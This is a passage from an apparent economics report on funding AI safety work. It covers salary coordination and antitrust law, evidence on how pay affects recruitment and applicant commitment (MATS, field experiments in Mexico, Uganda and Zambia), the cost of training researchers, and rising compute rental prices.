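British organisations face similar limits. Employers who coordinate pay can be fined up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to Scanlan (2026) in *When Hiring Becomes Collusion*. WSGR reports that in 2025 the UK regulator settled with five companies after finding that they had shared pay rates for freelance sports broadcasting staff, partly to "avoid getting into a bidding war".

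Even sharing salary data can be risky. Under the 2016 guidance, an exchange might be lawful if a neutral third party ran it, the data were fairly old and nobody could identify a single employer. In 2025 the DOJ and FTC warned that exchanges through a third party can still be illegal if they harm competition. In May 2026 LeadingAge, an association of nonprofits that care for older people, asked for the return of earlier "safe harbors", conditions under which organisations could collect and analyse members' data without fear of prosecution. The FTC and DOJ have been gathering views on new guidance that may cover data sharing and collaboration over labour. Until they publish it, safety nonprofits would be wise to take legal advice before comparing pay. Figures on where people worked before carry less risk if they leave out current salaries.

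### Limits set by a funder

A lawyer who has worked on antitrust and AI safety thought, informally, that a US funder that decides on its own to make a common salary cap a condition of its grants might take less legal risk than employers who agree on a cap with one another. The risk would grow if grantees asked for the cap or several funders agreed on it together, because the funder could then look like a go-between for competing employers. The lawyer also doubted that organisations could defend a joint pay scale by saying they share a funder, since they are legally separate.

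A cap also has practical problems. It stops nonprofits from outbidding one another but doesn't stop the labs from outbidding them. A cap of $250,000 would be below the lowest salary in METR's current range for technical staff. An organisation with other donors could use their money to pay above the cap, and one that relied on the capped grant would lose people to it. If a funder set the cap high enough to compete with the labs for research leads, it would do little to restrain pay for operations staff, for whom the case that they are overpaid is stronger. Separate caps for each kind of job would avoid this, but the funder would need to know what each job is worth and update the caps whenever the market changed.

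## Does higher pay bring more people into safety work?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the supply elasticity of safety researchers, which is how much their number changes with pay. Funders need to know this when they cap salaries or pay for higher ones. Estimating it would require pay to change while everything else that affects people's choices stayed the same, including what the labs offer and how much attention AI gets. The direct evidence consists of surveys, application counts and employers' accounts, none of which covers a case where pay alone changed.

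### What trainees would accept

The closest thing to a measurement comes from MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors for two or three months. Its trainees received $40 an hour in summer 2023. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports the lowest stipend for which former trainees later said they would have come. The average was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35 per cent would have come for nothing. Since $30 an hour would have been enough for 85 per cent of them, MATS chose that rate for the following winter.

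These answers give the lowest wage each person would have accepted, so they imply a supply elasticity. If everyone in the survey would have come for $40 an hour and 85 per cent for $30, a 25 per cent pay cut loses 15 per cent of them, which is an elasticity of about 0.6. But the survey only covered people who had accepted a place, and they answered after learning how useful the programme was, so it can't show how many more people would have come for $50. The programme was also short and included free housing and food, and some alumni said their answers were low because they had savings or a job they could go back to.

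In a later MATS survey, 30 per cent of 72 alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This adds little evidence, because many of the same people may have answered both surveys. The later report also gives the summer 2023 stipend as $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, which doesn't match the starting point in the earlier report.

The pay cut let MATS accept about 18 more people, and its staff heard of one person who didn't apply because of the cut. People who don't apply rarely explain why, and MATS changed other parts of the programme at the same time. It accepted only 15 per cent of its 429 applicants, so it could have lost many of them and still filled every place. The cut may have put off some strong candidates, but the number of trainees depended on MATS's budget and its mentors' time.

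### More applicants without much more pay

MATS's applicant pool has since grown about fivefold. It reached 878 for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026, according to MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*. MATS paid a stipend of $15,000 for 12 weeks in summer 2026, or about $31 an hour, only 4 per cent more than in winter 2023–24 and probably less after inflation. Interest in the field must have grown for reasons other than pay. Anyone who compared salaries and applicant numbers over these years could easily mistake that growth for an effect of pay.

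Far fewer people were ready to start than applied. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 after removing duplicates. Of these, 804 reached the final stage, mentors ranked 189 as people they might take, and 126 received offers, which left 63 on the waiting list. MATS (2026) found that the information in applications explained only 8 to 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort, so some of the more than 2,000 applicants who received no offer may have been just as good.

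MATS attracts this many people even though Anthropic pays fellows in its own safety programme $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026. Anthropic has also said that over 40 per cent of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. The strongest candidates may prefer Anthropic, in which case MATS's low stipend lowers the quality of its trainees even though it still fills its places.

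MATS may now have the data for a better test. In autumn 2026 it offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. For winter 2027 it offered a stipend of $19,200 and a compute budget of $24,000 for the whole programme. If both programmes last about three months, the stipend rose by 28 per cent while the compute budget stayed the same. The season and the choice of research topics could also affect who applies, but comparing the two groups of applicants would still be more informative than anything published so far.

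### Accounts from employers and candidates

Employers say pay matters for experienced staff. Elizabeth Barnes, who runs METR, says it has to compete directly with frontier labs for the people it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues call pay a major barrier to recruiting technical staff at the EU AI Office. Both claims are plausible, but neither includes a count of people who turned down a job because of the salary. Labs also offer things besides money, such as access to their newest models, so even a count of people who chose a lab would not show how much pay mattered.

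Candidates' answers often mix pay with other factors. *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* surveyed 17 people who worked in AI safety in Australia and New Zealand and 20 who hoped to. They rated a lack of local, well-paying jobs at 3.11 as an obstacle and a lack of mentorship at 3.03, a difference too small to mean much in a survey of this size. A person who can't find any local job would also give the same answer as one who finds the local jobs badly paid.

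*Considerations on Compensation*, an essay by a software engineer, suggests that some people who keep well-paid jobs in order to donate would switch to safety work if they could still afford a house or children, or if they worried less about getting back into industry later. It adds that high salaries might also attract engineers who have never heard of the field, but probably wouldn't persuade anyone who already knows the arguments and finds them unconvincing. When a donor switches, the field may gain a researcher but lose a donation, so an engineer who used to give $60,000 a year to safety groups in effect costs the field that much on top of a salary.

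Job security may matter as well as pay. In the 2024 MATS survey, one former trainee who had been applying for safety jobs for years said that working on short-term grants had become too stressful. A longer contract might keep such a person in the field more cheaply than a raise.

### Have employers already made the offers that would work?

Someone from 80,000 Hours guessed, in an online discussion about effective altruism funding, that doubling salaries at effective altruism organisations would enlarge the talent pool by only about 10 per cent. That is a supply elasticity of 0.14. If it applied to the whole AI safety field, doubling the wage budget would buy 9 per cent more labour and raise pay by 84 per cent. The commenter argued that further raises would achieve little because organisations already offer more when they think it will secure someone. In the commenter's experience, salary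 was a key factor in probably fewer than 20 per cent of people's decisions between 80,000 Hours and other organisations.

Others asked why higher pay, the usual remedy for a labour shortage, should fail here. The movement's organisations had complained for years that they couldn't find the staff they needed, which usually happens when pay is too low. One commenter also doubted that members care so little about money, arguing that if 90 per cent of them didn't care where their pay fell between $50,000 and $200,000, most who work in software and consulting would give away more than half their income, and far fewer do.

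The commenter from 80,000 Hours gave an example in which ten people earn $100,000 each and each does work worth $1 million a year. If the organisation has to double everyone's pay to attract an eleventh, its wage bill rises by $1.2 million and it gains $1 million of work. If a 20 per cent raise is enough, the wage bill rises by only $320,000. The organisation breaks even at a raise of about 80 per cent, which corresponds to an elasticity of labour supply of 0.16.

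So large raises could be justified even if they attract very few more people, as long as each person's work is worth ten times their pay. If each person's work is worth $300,000 instead, the organisation can afford a raise of only 18 per cent, and the elasticity has to be at least 0.57. The commenter would stop well short of the break-even point because there may be better uses for the money, high pay can damage a charity's reputation, and salaries are harder to cut than to raise.

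Both sides can accept that employers raise their offers to candidates they want. But those offers don't reach people who saw the advertised salary and never applied, and the employer can't tell how many of them there are. The "20 per cent" figure can't be used to estimate their number either, because it describes people who had already applied and were choosing between 80,000 Hours and other organisations.

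An organisation could test this by advertising similar jobs at randomly chosen salaries and counting how many applicants from outside the field are good enough to hire. If doubling the salary produced only about 10 per cent more of them, the sceptic would be right that higher pay brings in few new people. If a 20 per cent raise produced the same increase, organisations have probably been offering too little. Employers could also record how often candidates who decline an offer accept an improved one, which would show whether employers have already made all the offers that work.

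### Capable people in consultancies

Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for people at IT consultancies who could train a small language model from scratch, turn a research paper into working code and find out why a model was misbehaving. With funding from Coefficient Giving, they screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. Those 403 employed about 3.3 million people in total.

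Two reviewers judged 585 LinkedIn profiles by hand. Schons and colleagues used those judgments to measure how often three keyword searches and three language models made mistakes, then combined all six in a statistical model. They ran the language models on about 250,000 profiles but used only keyword counts for the largest firms. The final estimate was 1,121 people, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165.

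Even that wide interval depends on assumptions about how rare such people are. In the hand-checked profiles, the combined method accepted about 7 per cent of unsuitable people. The same error rate across 3.3 million employees would produce about 240,000 false matches, so the model needs a starting assumption, for instance that only about one in 1,000 people at the largest firms qualifies. The method can also miss suitable people. It found only nine among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which Schons and colleagues attribute to assumptions designed for consultancies and to the lack of language-model readings for that company.

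The practical trials are more convincing. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, many of them outside the sample of 403, about a two-month safety project. Twenty applied, and eight took part in a trial that gave each three days to implement a method for making an AI model forget information. Three companies scored above 90 per cent and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one and three failed. AI agents using GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 30 to 40 per cent on the same task. The trials took place in summer 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

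Some consultants can do this work, but Schons and colleagues didn't ask them whether they would leave their jobs or what salary they would want, so a pool of 1,121 people could supply hundreds of researchers or almost none. A safety organisation could instead hire the companies, and the consultants would keep their current jobs. Most of the companies in the trials charged between $45 and $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for a 2,000-hour year.

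Hiring consultants would not solve the shortage of research leads, and might make it worse. Even highly competent companies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to set the goals and direct the research.

### Why experienced people are harder to add

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical safety work. They said there were many talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them, even at organisations with money to spend. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations prefer recruits who need little help. These are impressions from interviews, and MATS itself trains researchers. But its own mentors reported something similar in the winter 2023–24 programme, when 95 per cent said that taking another trainee would slow their own projects.

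Raising junior salaries would therefore mostly attract more applicants for jobs that are already hard to get, though it might improve the quality of the people hired.

Pay probably matters more to experienced people, who tend to have better-paid alternatives and may have a mortgage or children. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that training fellowships suit beginners better than established professionals, who would have to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a few months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. Money would remove only part of the difficulty. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience described entering the field as their most complicated career change.

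Higher salaries might bring in managers fairly quickly, since an engineering manager at a technology company could learn enough about AI safety to run a team. But most people who can lead safety research today already work in the field, so paying them more would mainly affect whether they work at a nonprofit, a university or a lab.

### The cost of a pay rise and of training

Besides higher pay, the main way to add researchers is to train them. The winter 2027 MATS stipend and compute budget come to $43,200 per person. If housing, meals, travel and staff add another 50 per cent, the total is about $65,000. MATS says that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field, but some would have done so anyway. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 37 per cent said they would otherwise have spent that winter doing alignment research on their own or with another mentor. If the same share of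 successful alumni would have joined the field without MATS, about 47 per cent of trainees are additional researchers (0.75 × 0.63), and each additional researcher costs about $137,000.

Many trainees stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS has recently accepted about 80 per cent of those who apply for one, according to its *Autumn 2026* page. If every trainee took a six-month extension at the same monthly cost, the cost per additional researcher would triple to about $411,000.

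Suppose 100 researchers each earn $178,000, the most common pay in Kidd's data for 2023. Raising their pay by 10 per cent costs $1.78 million a year. The next table divides that cost by the number of people the raise would attract at different elasticities. It leaves out the new researchers' own salaries, which the field has to pay in every case, and assumes that the people MATS trains stay for four years.

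| Way of adding researchers | Cost per added researcher, first year | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% raise, elasticity 0.14 | $1.3 million | $5.3 million |
| 10% raise, elasticity 0.5 | $365,000 | $1.5 million |
| 10% raise, elasticity 1 | $178,000 | $712,000 |
| 10% raise, elasticity 2 | $85,000 | $339,000 |
| Training, no extension | $137,000 | $137,000 |
| Training with a six-month extension | $411,000 | $411,000 |

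Training looks cheaper than a raise over four years unless the elasticity is high, mainly because a raise goes to everyone every year, while training is a single expense. If the cost of training includes the extension, the elasticity would have to be about 1.7 for a raise to match training. This comparison leaves out any effect a raise has on keeping staff or attracting better ones. It also overstates the value of training to donors who only want to add researchers outside the labs, since an unknown share of MATS alumni work at labs. That share can't be worked out from MATS's 2025 alumni survey, because it counts most respondents under both safety organisations and frontier labs.

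The two methods also bring in different people. Training mainly produces beginners. By one estimate, safety fellowships of all kinds expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026. Training another person is worth much less if no organisation can supervise them afterwards. Training also produces some future leaders. Mentors in winter 2023–24 thought that 16 per cent of the trainees they assessed could found a new safety research organisation. If the mentors were right, training costs about $400,000 for each potential founder, at $65,000 a place.

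Training places also depend on senior people. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 trainees in each cohort, so doubling its intake would require many more mentors or twice as many trainees per mentor. A raise limited to experienced researchers would cost much less than a raise for everyone, and could be worth the money if it brought in people who then supervised others.

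## Does higher pay change who applies and who accepts?

A pay rise may change what kind of people join a safety organisation as well as how many. It could attract people who are more capable and would otherwise take better-paid jobs elsewhere. But it could also attract people who care less about the mission, because those who care most would have joined anyway.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, fit both predictions into one model. Leaving out chance changes in a person's other offers, someone takes a job with a mission if

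w + π ≥ v

where w is the salary, v is what the person could earn elsewhere and π is the value in money that the person puts on the mission. The reservation wage is therefore v − π. It is high for people with good alternatives and for people who don't care much about the mission, and a raise brings in some of each.

If ability and commitment are unrelated in the population, higher pay lowers the average commitment of applicants. If abler people tend to be more committed, higher pay can raise both average ability and average commitment. In the model, this happens when each extra dollar of π is associated with more than a dollar of extra outside pay.

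### Four candidates

Suppose four people are considering a job at a safety nonprofit. Commitment here means the share of their outside pay they would give up to take the job.

| Candidate | Ability (out of 10) | Pay elsewhere | Commitment | Reservation wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | $180,000 | 40% | $108,000 |
| Ben | 6 | $200,000 | 30% | $140,000 |
| Cara | 7 | $220,000 | 10% | $198,000 |
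| Dan | 9 | $500,000 | 50% | $250,000 |

The next table shows who applies at three different salaries.

| Salary | Applicants | Average ability | Average commitment | Ablest applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | Ana, Ben | 5.5 | 35% | Ben |
| $200,000 | Ana, Ben, Cara | 6.0 | 27% | Cara |
| $250,000 | All four | 6.8 | 33% | Dan |

Raising the salary from $150,000 to $200,000 attracts Cara, who is more capable than Ben but cares much less about safety, as the pessimists fear. Raising it to $250,000 attracts Dan, who is the most capable and the most committed. He stayed away at lower salaries because he would have had to give up too much.

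The effect of higher pay also depends on how the employer chooses among applicants. If it always hires the most able applicant, raising the salary from $150,000 to $250,000 replaces Ben with Dan, and commitment rises from 30 to 50 per cent. If it picks applicants at random, expected commitment falls slightly, from 35 to 33 per cent.

### Higher pay for Mexican public jobs

In 2011 the Mexican government wanted to hire 350 people to work in poor and often violent municipalities, where they would find out which public services were missing. It advertised the jobs through colleges in 106 places. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 of these places, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Applicants took a three-hour exam that measured their ability, personality and motivation.

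Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that the higher salary attracted abler people. Applicants who saw it had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored half a point (0.19 standard deviations) higher on a 12-question intelligence test. The higher salary also doubled the number of applicants per site who had earned more than 5,500 pesos a month, from about three to six, although even the higher salary was below that amount.

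These applicants did not seem less public-spirited. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service, though job applicants have a reason to give flattering answers. The evidence on their past behaviour was mixed. About 61 per cent of applicants at the low-paying sites had done charity work in the past year, and the share was roughly 10 percentage points lower at the high-paying sites. Volunteering rates were almost the same.

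J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, notes in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* that the study it summarises didn't examine whether more capable applicants did the job better.

Higher pay also led more people to accept. The government drew names at random from the eligible applicants, and 43 per cent of those it selected at the lower salary took the job. The higher salary raised this by 15 percentage points. Most of the increase came from a 13.5-point fall in the share of candidates the government could not reach, while the share who refused fell by only 1.7 points. Some of those it could not reach had probably found other work or lost interest in the three or four weeks since the exam. A safety nonprofit that counts only the people who turn it down over pay could therefore miss most of the effect of its salaries.

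Pay mattered most for the least attractive jobs. When the job was more than 200 kilometres from home, about 80 per cent of the candidates the government reached accepted at the higher salary, compared with 25 per cent at the lower one. Higher pay might similarly make the most difference for AI safety jobs that require people to move.

Dal Bó and colleagues also used the experiment to estimate a supply elasticity. Offering a third more pay brought 26.3 per cent more applicants per site and a 35.2 per cent higher acceptance rate. Together these would produce 71 per cent more recruits (1.263 × 1.352 = 1.71), an elasticity of about 2.15. But the increase in applicants was not statistically significant, and the rise in acceptances alone gives an elasticity of 1.07.

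An elasticity of 2.15 implies a marginal cost of about $293,000 per hire for a nonprofit that pays $200,000. There is no estimate for the whole safety field, and this elasticity can't be used as one. The Mexican government was a single employer offering temporary jobs, and other employers had no time to respond.

### Health promoters in Uganda

An experiment in Uganda gave more support to the pessimists. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied the earnings that the development charity BRAC advertised to women who might become village health promoters. According to a summary of the paper, Deserranno tested how the advertised earnings affected 6,845 women's views of the job and applications among another 4,863. Higher advertised earnings attracted 36 per cent more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill a vacancy.

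But women who heard the higher figures thought the job did less good for the community, and those who cared most about helping others were less likely to apply. Deserranno found that the most socially motivated promoters stayed longer and performed better, so BRAC missed out on good workers.

In the model's terms, higher earnings increased w but also lowered π, because women treated the pay as information about the job. Suppose a high salary makes Ben think a nonprofit is more commercial than he had believed, and his commitment falls from 30 to 20 per cent. His reservation wage rises from $140,000 to $160,000, so raising the offer from $150,000 to $155,000 would lead him to turn it down.

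This could happen at a safety nonprofit, but the effect was probably stronger in Uganda. The promoters' job combined health work with selling, so applicants could reasonably wonder which mattered more. Someone who has read METR's evaluations already knows what METR does and has less need to guess from its salaries, though a newcomer choosing between unfamiliar organisations might rely more on pay.

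### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of advertising career prospects, not pay. In 2010 Zambia was creating a new civil service job for health workers in remote villages, where charities had previously relied on informal helpers. The recruitment posters didn't give a salary. In half of the 48 districts, they advertised the job as a possible route to becoming a nurse or clinical officer, and in the other half they emphasised serving the community.

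Everyone who got the job had the same pay and prospects and trained together for a year, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied. As a check, the researchers gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that described benefits of the job. Before the training, recruits from the career districts put 38 per cent more weight on career prospects than the others. After it, the two groups gave similar answers.

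The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others. The most talented applicants, though, cared just as much as their counterparts in the other districts. Like Dan, they had other options and were unlikely to apply unless the work mattered to them. Because the selection panels weighted talent heavily, the people they hired from the career districts were more talented than those hired elsewhere and cared no less about helping others.

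These recruits also did better work. They visited 29 per cent more households and held twice as many community meetings, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 per cent. Staff from the two groups were equally likely to stay, and few used the job as a stepping stone. By 2019, only five of the original 307 health workers had applied for higher professional training.

A higher salary might not have had the same effect as better prospects, and changing the recruitment message doesn't always work. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, describes a later experiment in Sierra Leone in which changes to recruitment made little difference to public services, while financial incentives and community monitoring did matter.

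### Is accepting low pay a test of commitment?

People in the effective altruism movement have had the same argument about their own organisations. As the movement's funding grew, one member warned that high salaries would attract people who cared less about doing good and would influence what the organisations did. For example, a less committed researcher might choose the most interesting questions over the most useful ones, and a less committed operations manager might hire similar people, who would then hire more. The member had seen two such colleagues disrupt the work of ten others and almost drive away some of the best.

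The member also argued that high pay could put off the most altruistic candidates, because a well-paid post will probably attract somebody else who is good, so taking it seems to add less. Deserranno's results show that high pay can deter such people, although the Ugandan women had a different reason.

The member worried about organisations regularly paying more than $150,000 or more than 120 per cent of the market rate, and suggested paying about 80 per cent of that rate, or less for the highest earners. Someone who could earn $200,000 in business might get $120,000. METR and Redwood now advertise salaries far above that.

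The Zambian experiment supports the claim that better rewards make the average applicant less altruistic, but not the conclusion that the people hired will be less altruistic too. The member thought careful hiring could solve the problem in principle, but doubted that recruiters could tell a seven-tenths altruistic candidate from an eight-tenths one. The Zambian panels got altruistic recruits mainly by looking for talent, which is easier to test than altruism.

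That method depends on employers recognising talent, and in safety research they may not be very good at it. In MATS's data, applications explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings. An organisation that can't tell its strongest applicants from the rest will hire people closer to the average applicant, so it has more reason to worry about how raising pay changes the whole pool.

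Critics replied that willingness to accept low pay is a poor measure of commitment. Some very committed people support children, ageing parents or a partner who can't work. One commenter said employers generally can't legally pay them more for that reason, so a low salary excludes them. And many people from the wider charity sector would accept modest pay without sharing the movement's priorities. The member doubted that many of them would want to work on something as unusual as AI safety.

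Survey evidence from the general population shows a correlation of only about 0.24 between people's willingness to give to others, including distant strangers, and their interest in finding the most effective ways to help, so each trait explained about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Neither trait is the same as accepting a low salary. One researcher objected that 0.24 is fairly high for personality traits, and added that the questions had been chosen partly because they predicted interest in effective altruism, which could distort the correlation.

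A low salary is an imperfect test of commitment to safety and might achieve little. Suppose 100 people could do a job and half of them are committed to safety. A low salary is acceptable to 60 per cent of the committed people and 40 per cent of the others, many of whom have few better options. The employer can choose from 30 committed people and 20 others. The committed share rises only from 50 to 60 per cent, and the employer loses 20 committed candidates, probably including those with the best alternatives.

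The best argument for using low pay as a filter is that a pay cut is hard to fake. As a movement becomes better known, anyone can learn what to say in an interview. Anthropic has faced this problem without using low pay this way. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that its interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if the company's stock went to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and that the interviewer hadn't seemed to like the answer. Future candidates can read that post and prepare a better answer.

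The pay that applicants give up is a better test of their motivation, and a safety nonprofit can use it without offering low salaries. By the earlier estimates, a researcher who could earn $1 million at a lab gives up about $606,000 a year by joining METR on $394,000. If METR raised that salary by a third, the same proportion as in the Mexican experiment, the researcher would still give up about $475,000 a year. Few people would do that without caring about the work.

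This is much less true of support staff. If an IT administrator couldn't earn $250,000 elsewhere, accepting that salary from Redwood isn't evidence of their commitment. The warning about high salaries therefore applies better to operations jobs than to research, although operations managers also make decisions that depend on the organisation's purpose.

### Should mission-minded people cost Anthropic less?

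If people will accept less pay for work they believe in, Anthropic should be able to hire safety-minded researchers for less than its rivals pay other researchers. In an online discussion about pay at Anthropic and OpenAI, one participant compared this with SpaceX, whose staff put up with bad working conditions because they believe in its mission.

Another participant suggested that other effects could offset the discount. Few researchers care strongly about safety, so a company that insists on hiring them has a smaller pool to choose from. These researchers may also be more motivated and therefore worth more. The participant admitted that an exact offset would be suspicious, but even a partial one would make the discount hard to see in salaries.

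Stern's 2004 study of biologists found evidence that scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them publish their research. Stern compared different job offers made to the same person. The best scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way, so comparing offers between people could make it look as though freedom to publish comes with higher pay.

The same method could test whether Anthropic can hire researchers for less than other employers offer them. Researchers with offers from Anthropic, OpenAI and a nonprofit could report all three, and comparing offers to the same person would keep differences in ability from distorting the pay comparison. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI researchers.

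The limited evidence comes largely from Anthropic itself. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that many staff turned down offers from Meta and that Amodei refused to match them. This is consistent with a mission discount, in which people accept lower pay for work they believe in. But Anthropic's staff also held shares in a fast-growing company, so staying may also have been a good financial decision.

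Even if many of Anthropic's staff would work for less, the company may not save much money. With 5,300 employees, it can't fill every post with its keenest supporters, so it has to pay enough to attract the last person it needs. If an employer wanted all four people in the earlier example and paid them equally, it would have to offer $250,000 to get Dan. Ana would then receive more than twice her reservation wage, so her commitment wouldn't reduce what the employer pays her.

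### Researchers who could join a lab's safety team

The people in the experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia had very different job options from a safety researcher. Only 14 per cent of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and their average pay in their last job fell between the two salaries on offer. In Zambia, just over half of the people with the necessary qualifications were out of work or in unpaid work. A raise of a third could make the new job clearly better than their alternatives, but it would not do that for a researcher whose lab offer is worth more than twice the nonprofit's.

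These experiments are therefore probably a better guide to jobs where nonprofits pay roughly what other employers do, including many junior and operations roles. For experienced researchers, small raises may have little effect until pay approaches the lowest salary someone like Dan would accept.

Safety researchers also have a choice the other workers didn't, because they can join a lab and still work on safety. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked since 2019, to help Anthropic design the character of its Claude models. A Mexican applicant who went into business instead of the public sector gave up the public mission.

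This changes the calculation. The researcher now chooses the nonprofit only if

w + π(nonprofit) ≥ v + π(lab)

so what matters is how much more useful the nonprofit's work seems than the lab's. Dan would give up $250,000 a year to do safety work instead of a $500,000 job with no such purpose. Suppose a lab's safety team offers him the same $500,000, and he values its mission at $200,000. His reservation wage at the nonprofit rises from $250,000 to $450,000, though he cares about safety as much as before.

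So if Dan turns down the nonprofit, that doesn't show he lacks commitment. A nonprofit that pays low salaries mainly attracts people who think the work is more useful outside the labs or who have no lab offer. METR may want people with that belief, since it has to judge the labs independently. A nonprofit that just wants the best safety research has less reason to lose other candidates in order to select for that belief.

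## Do compute and office space cost more as safety budgets grow?

A researcher who chooses a nonprofit also needs computing power for experiments and a place to work. The compute bill depends on chip rental prices, what AI companies charge for using their models, and how much of either a project uses. These can move in opposite directions. Researchers who train or alter a model themselves usually rent chips by the hour. Those who test a company's model usually pay for each token, a short piece of text the model reads or writes.

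### The rent of a chip

Nvidia's H100 has been one of the most widely used AI chips since 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers of computing time every month, according to its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The table uses figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* to show what buyers paid per hour to rent one H100 under a one-year contract. The ranges leave out the cheapest 25% and most expensive 25% of the market.

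| Period | Price per H100-hour, one-year contract | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

The midpoint price of an H100 fell by 44 per cent between early 2023 and October 2025, then rose by 41 per cent in six months. Most people in the market had expected it to keep falling as Nvidia's newer chips arrived. Even after the rise, it was about a fifth lower than in early 2023.

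Small buyers had trouble with supply as well as price. By February 2026, providers had no H100s left to rent on demand (without a long contract). When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, half of the providers it asked had sold out. Yet its broader index, which combines advertised and contract prices, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from November 2025 to March 2026. Providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so a shortage can leave customers without chips before it raises the advertised price.

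SemiAnalysis also helps AI labs find chips to rent, which gives it a reason to exaggerate a shortage, but later prices from other sources also suggest one. Gopal and Jayaprakash, in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, reported for Reuters that the cloud company Nebius would raise its on-demand prices by 17 to 21 per cent from October 2026, its second increase in three months. The price of an H100 went from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said customers renewing multi-year contracts for H100s and similar chips were paying up to twice their original rate, though this is a seller's claim about its most extreme cases.

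Chip rents can also fall quickly. In November 2026 the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, which left data centres in Asia with spare capacity. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly rent for Nvidia's newer B300 chip then fell by 7 per cent to $7.19, which was still 58 per cent higher than a year earlier.

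The price a typical buyer pays is hard to determine. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed H100 rentals, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The two figures cover different rentals, so the gap doesn't measure the usual discount. S&P Global Energy has since announced daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips because differences between providers and contracts make prices hard to compare.

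### Who sets these prices?

Safety donors have almost no influence on compute prices. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than 2,000 times what donors give to AI safety in a year. That figure also covers buildings and equipment other than chips, but Nvidia's data-centre business alone took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October, according to Observer. At that rate, it takes in $300 million, roughly a year of safety donations, about every six hours.

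Even the largest increase in safety funding would have little effect on compute prices. The highest earlier estimate of new money would bring the field's spending to about $4.7 billion a year. If a fifth of that went on compute, it would be $940 million, or 0.13 per cent of the four companies' planned spending. If chip supply were fixed and other buyers kept their spending the same, prices would rise by about 0.1 per cent. The field is much closer to being a price-taker for chips than for engineers.

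Supply is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. Chip rental prices rose anyway because demand grew even faster. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the new demand to AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI spending newly raised capital on chips. It adds that labs kept renewing their contracts for older chips, which might otherwise have gone to smaller customers.

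A shortage of computer memory also raised the cost of compute. In early 2026, contract prices for two common types of memory were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of memory, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. Nebius' October price increases included a rise of about 41 per cent for memory.

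Safety organisations still have to pay these prices. If compute makes up 20 per cent of an organisation's costs, as in the earlier illustration, the 41 per cent rise in H100 contract prices adds about 8 per cent to its total costs. None of that increase comes from donors bidding against one another. Anthropic's listing, which enables its founders and staff to give more, could indirectly push up compute prices if the company spends the money it raised on compute.

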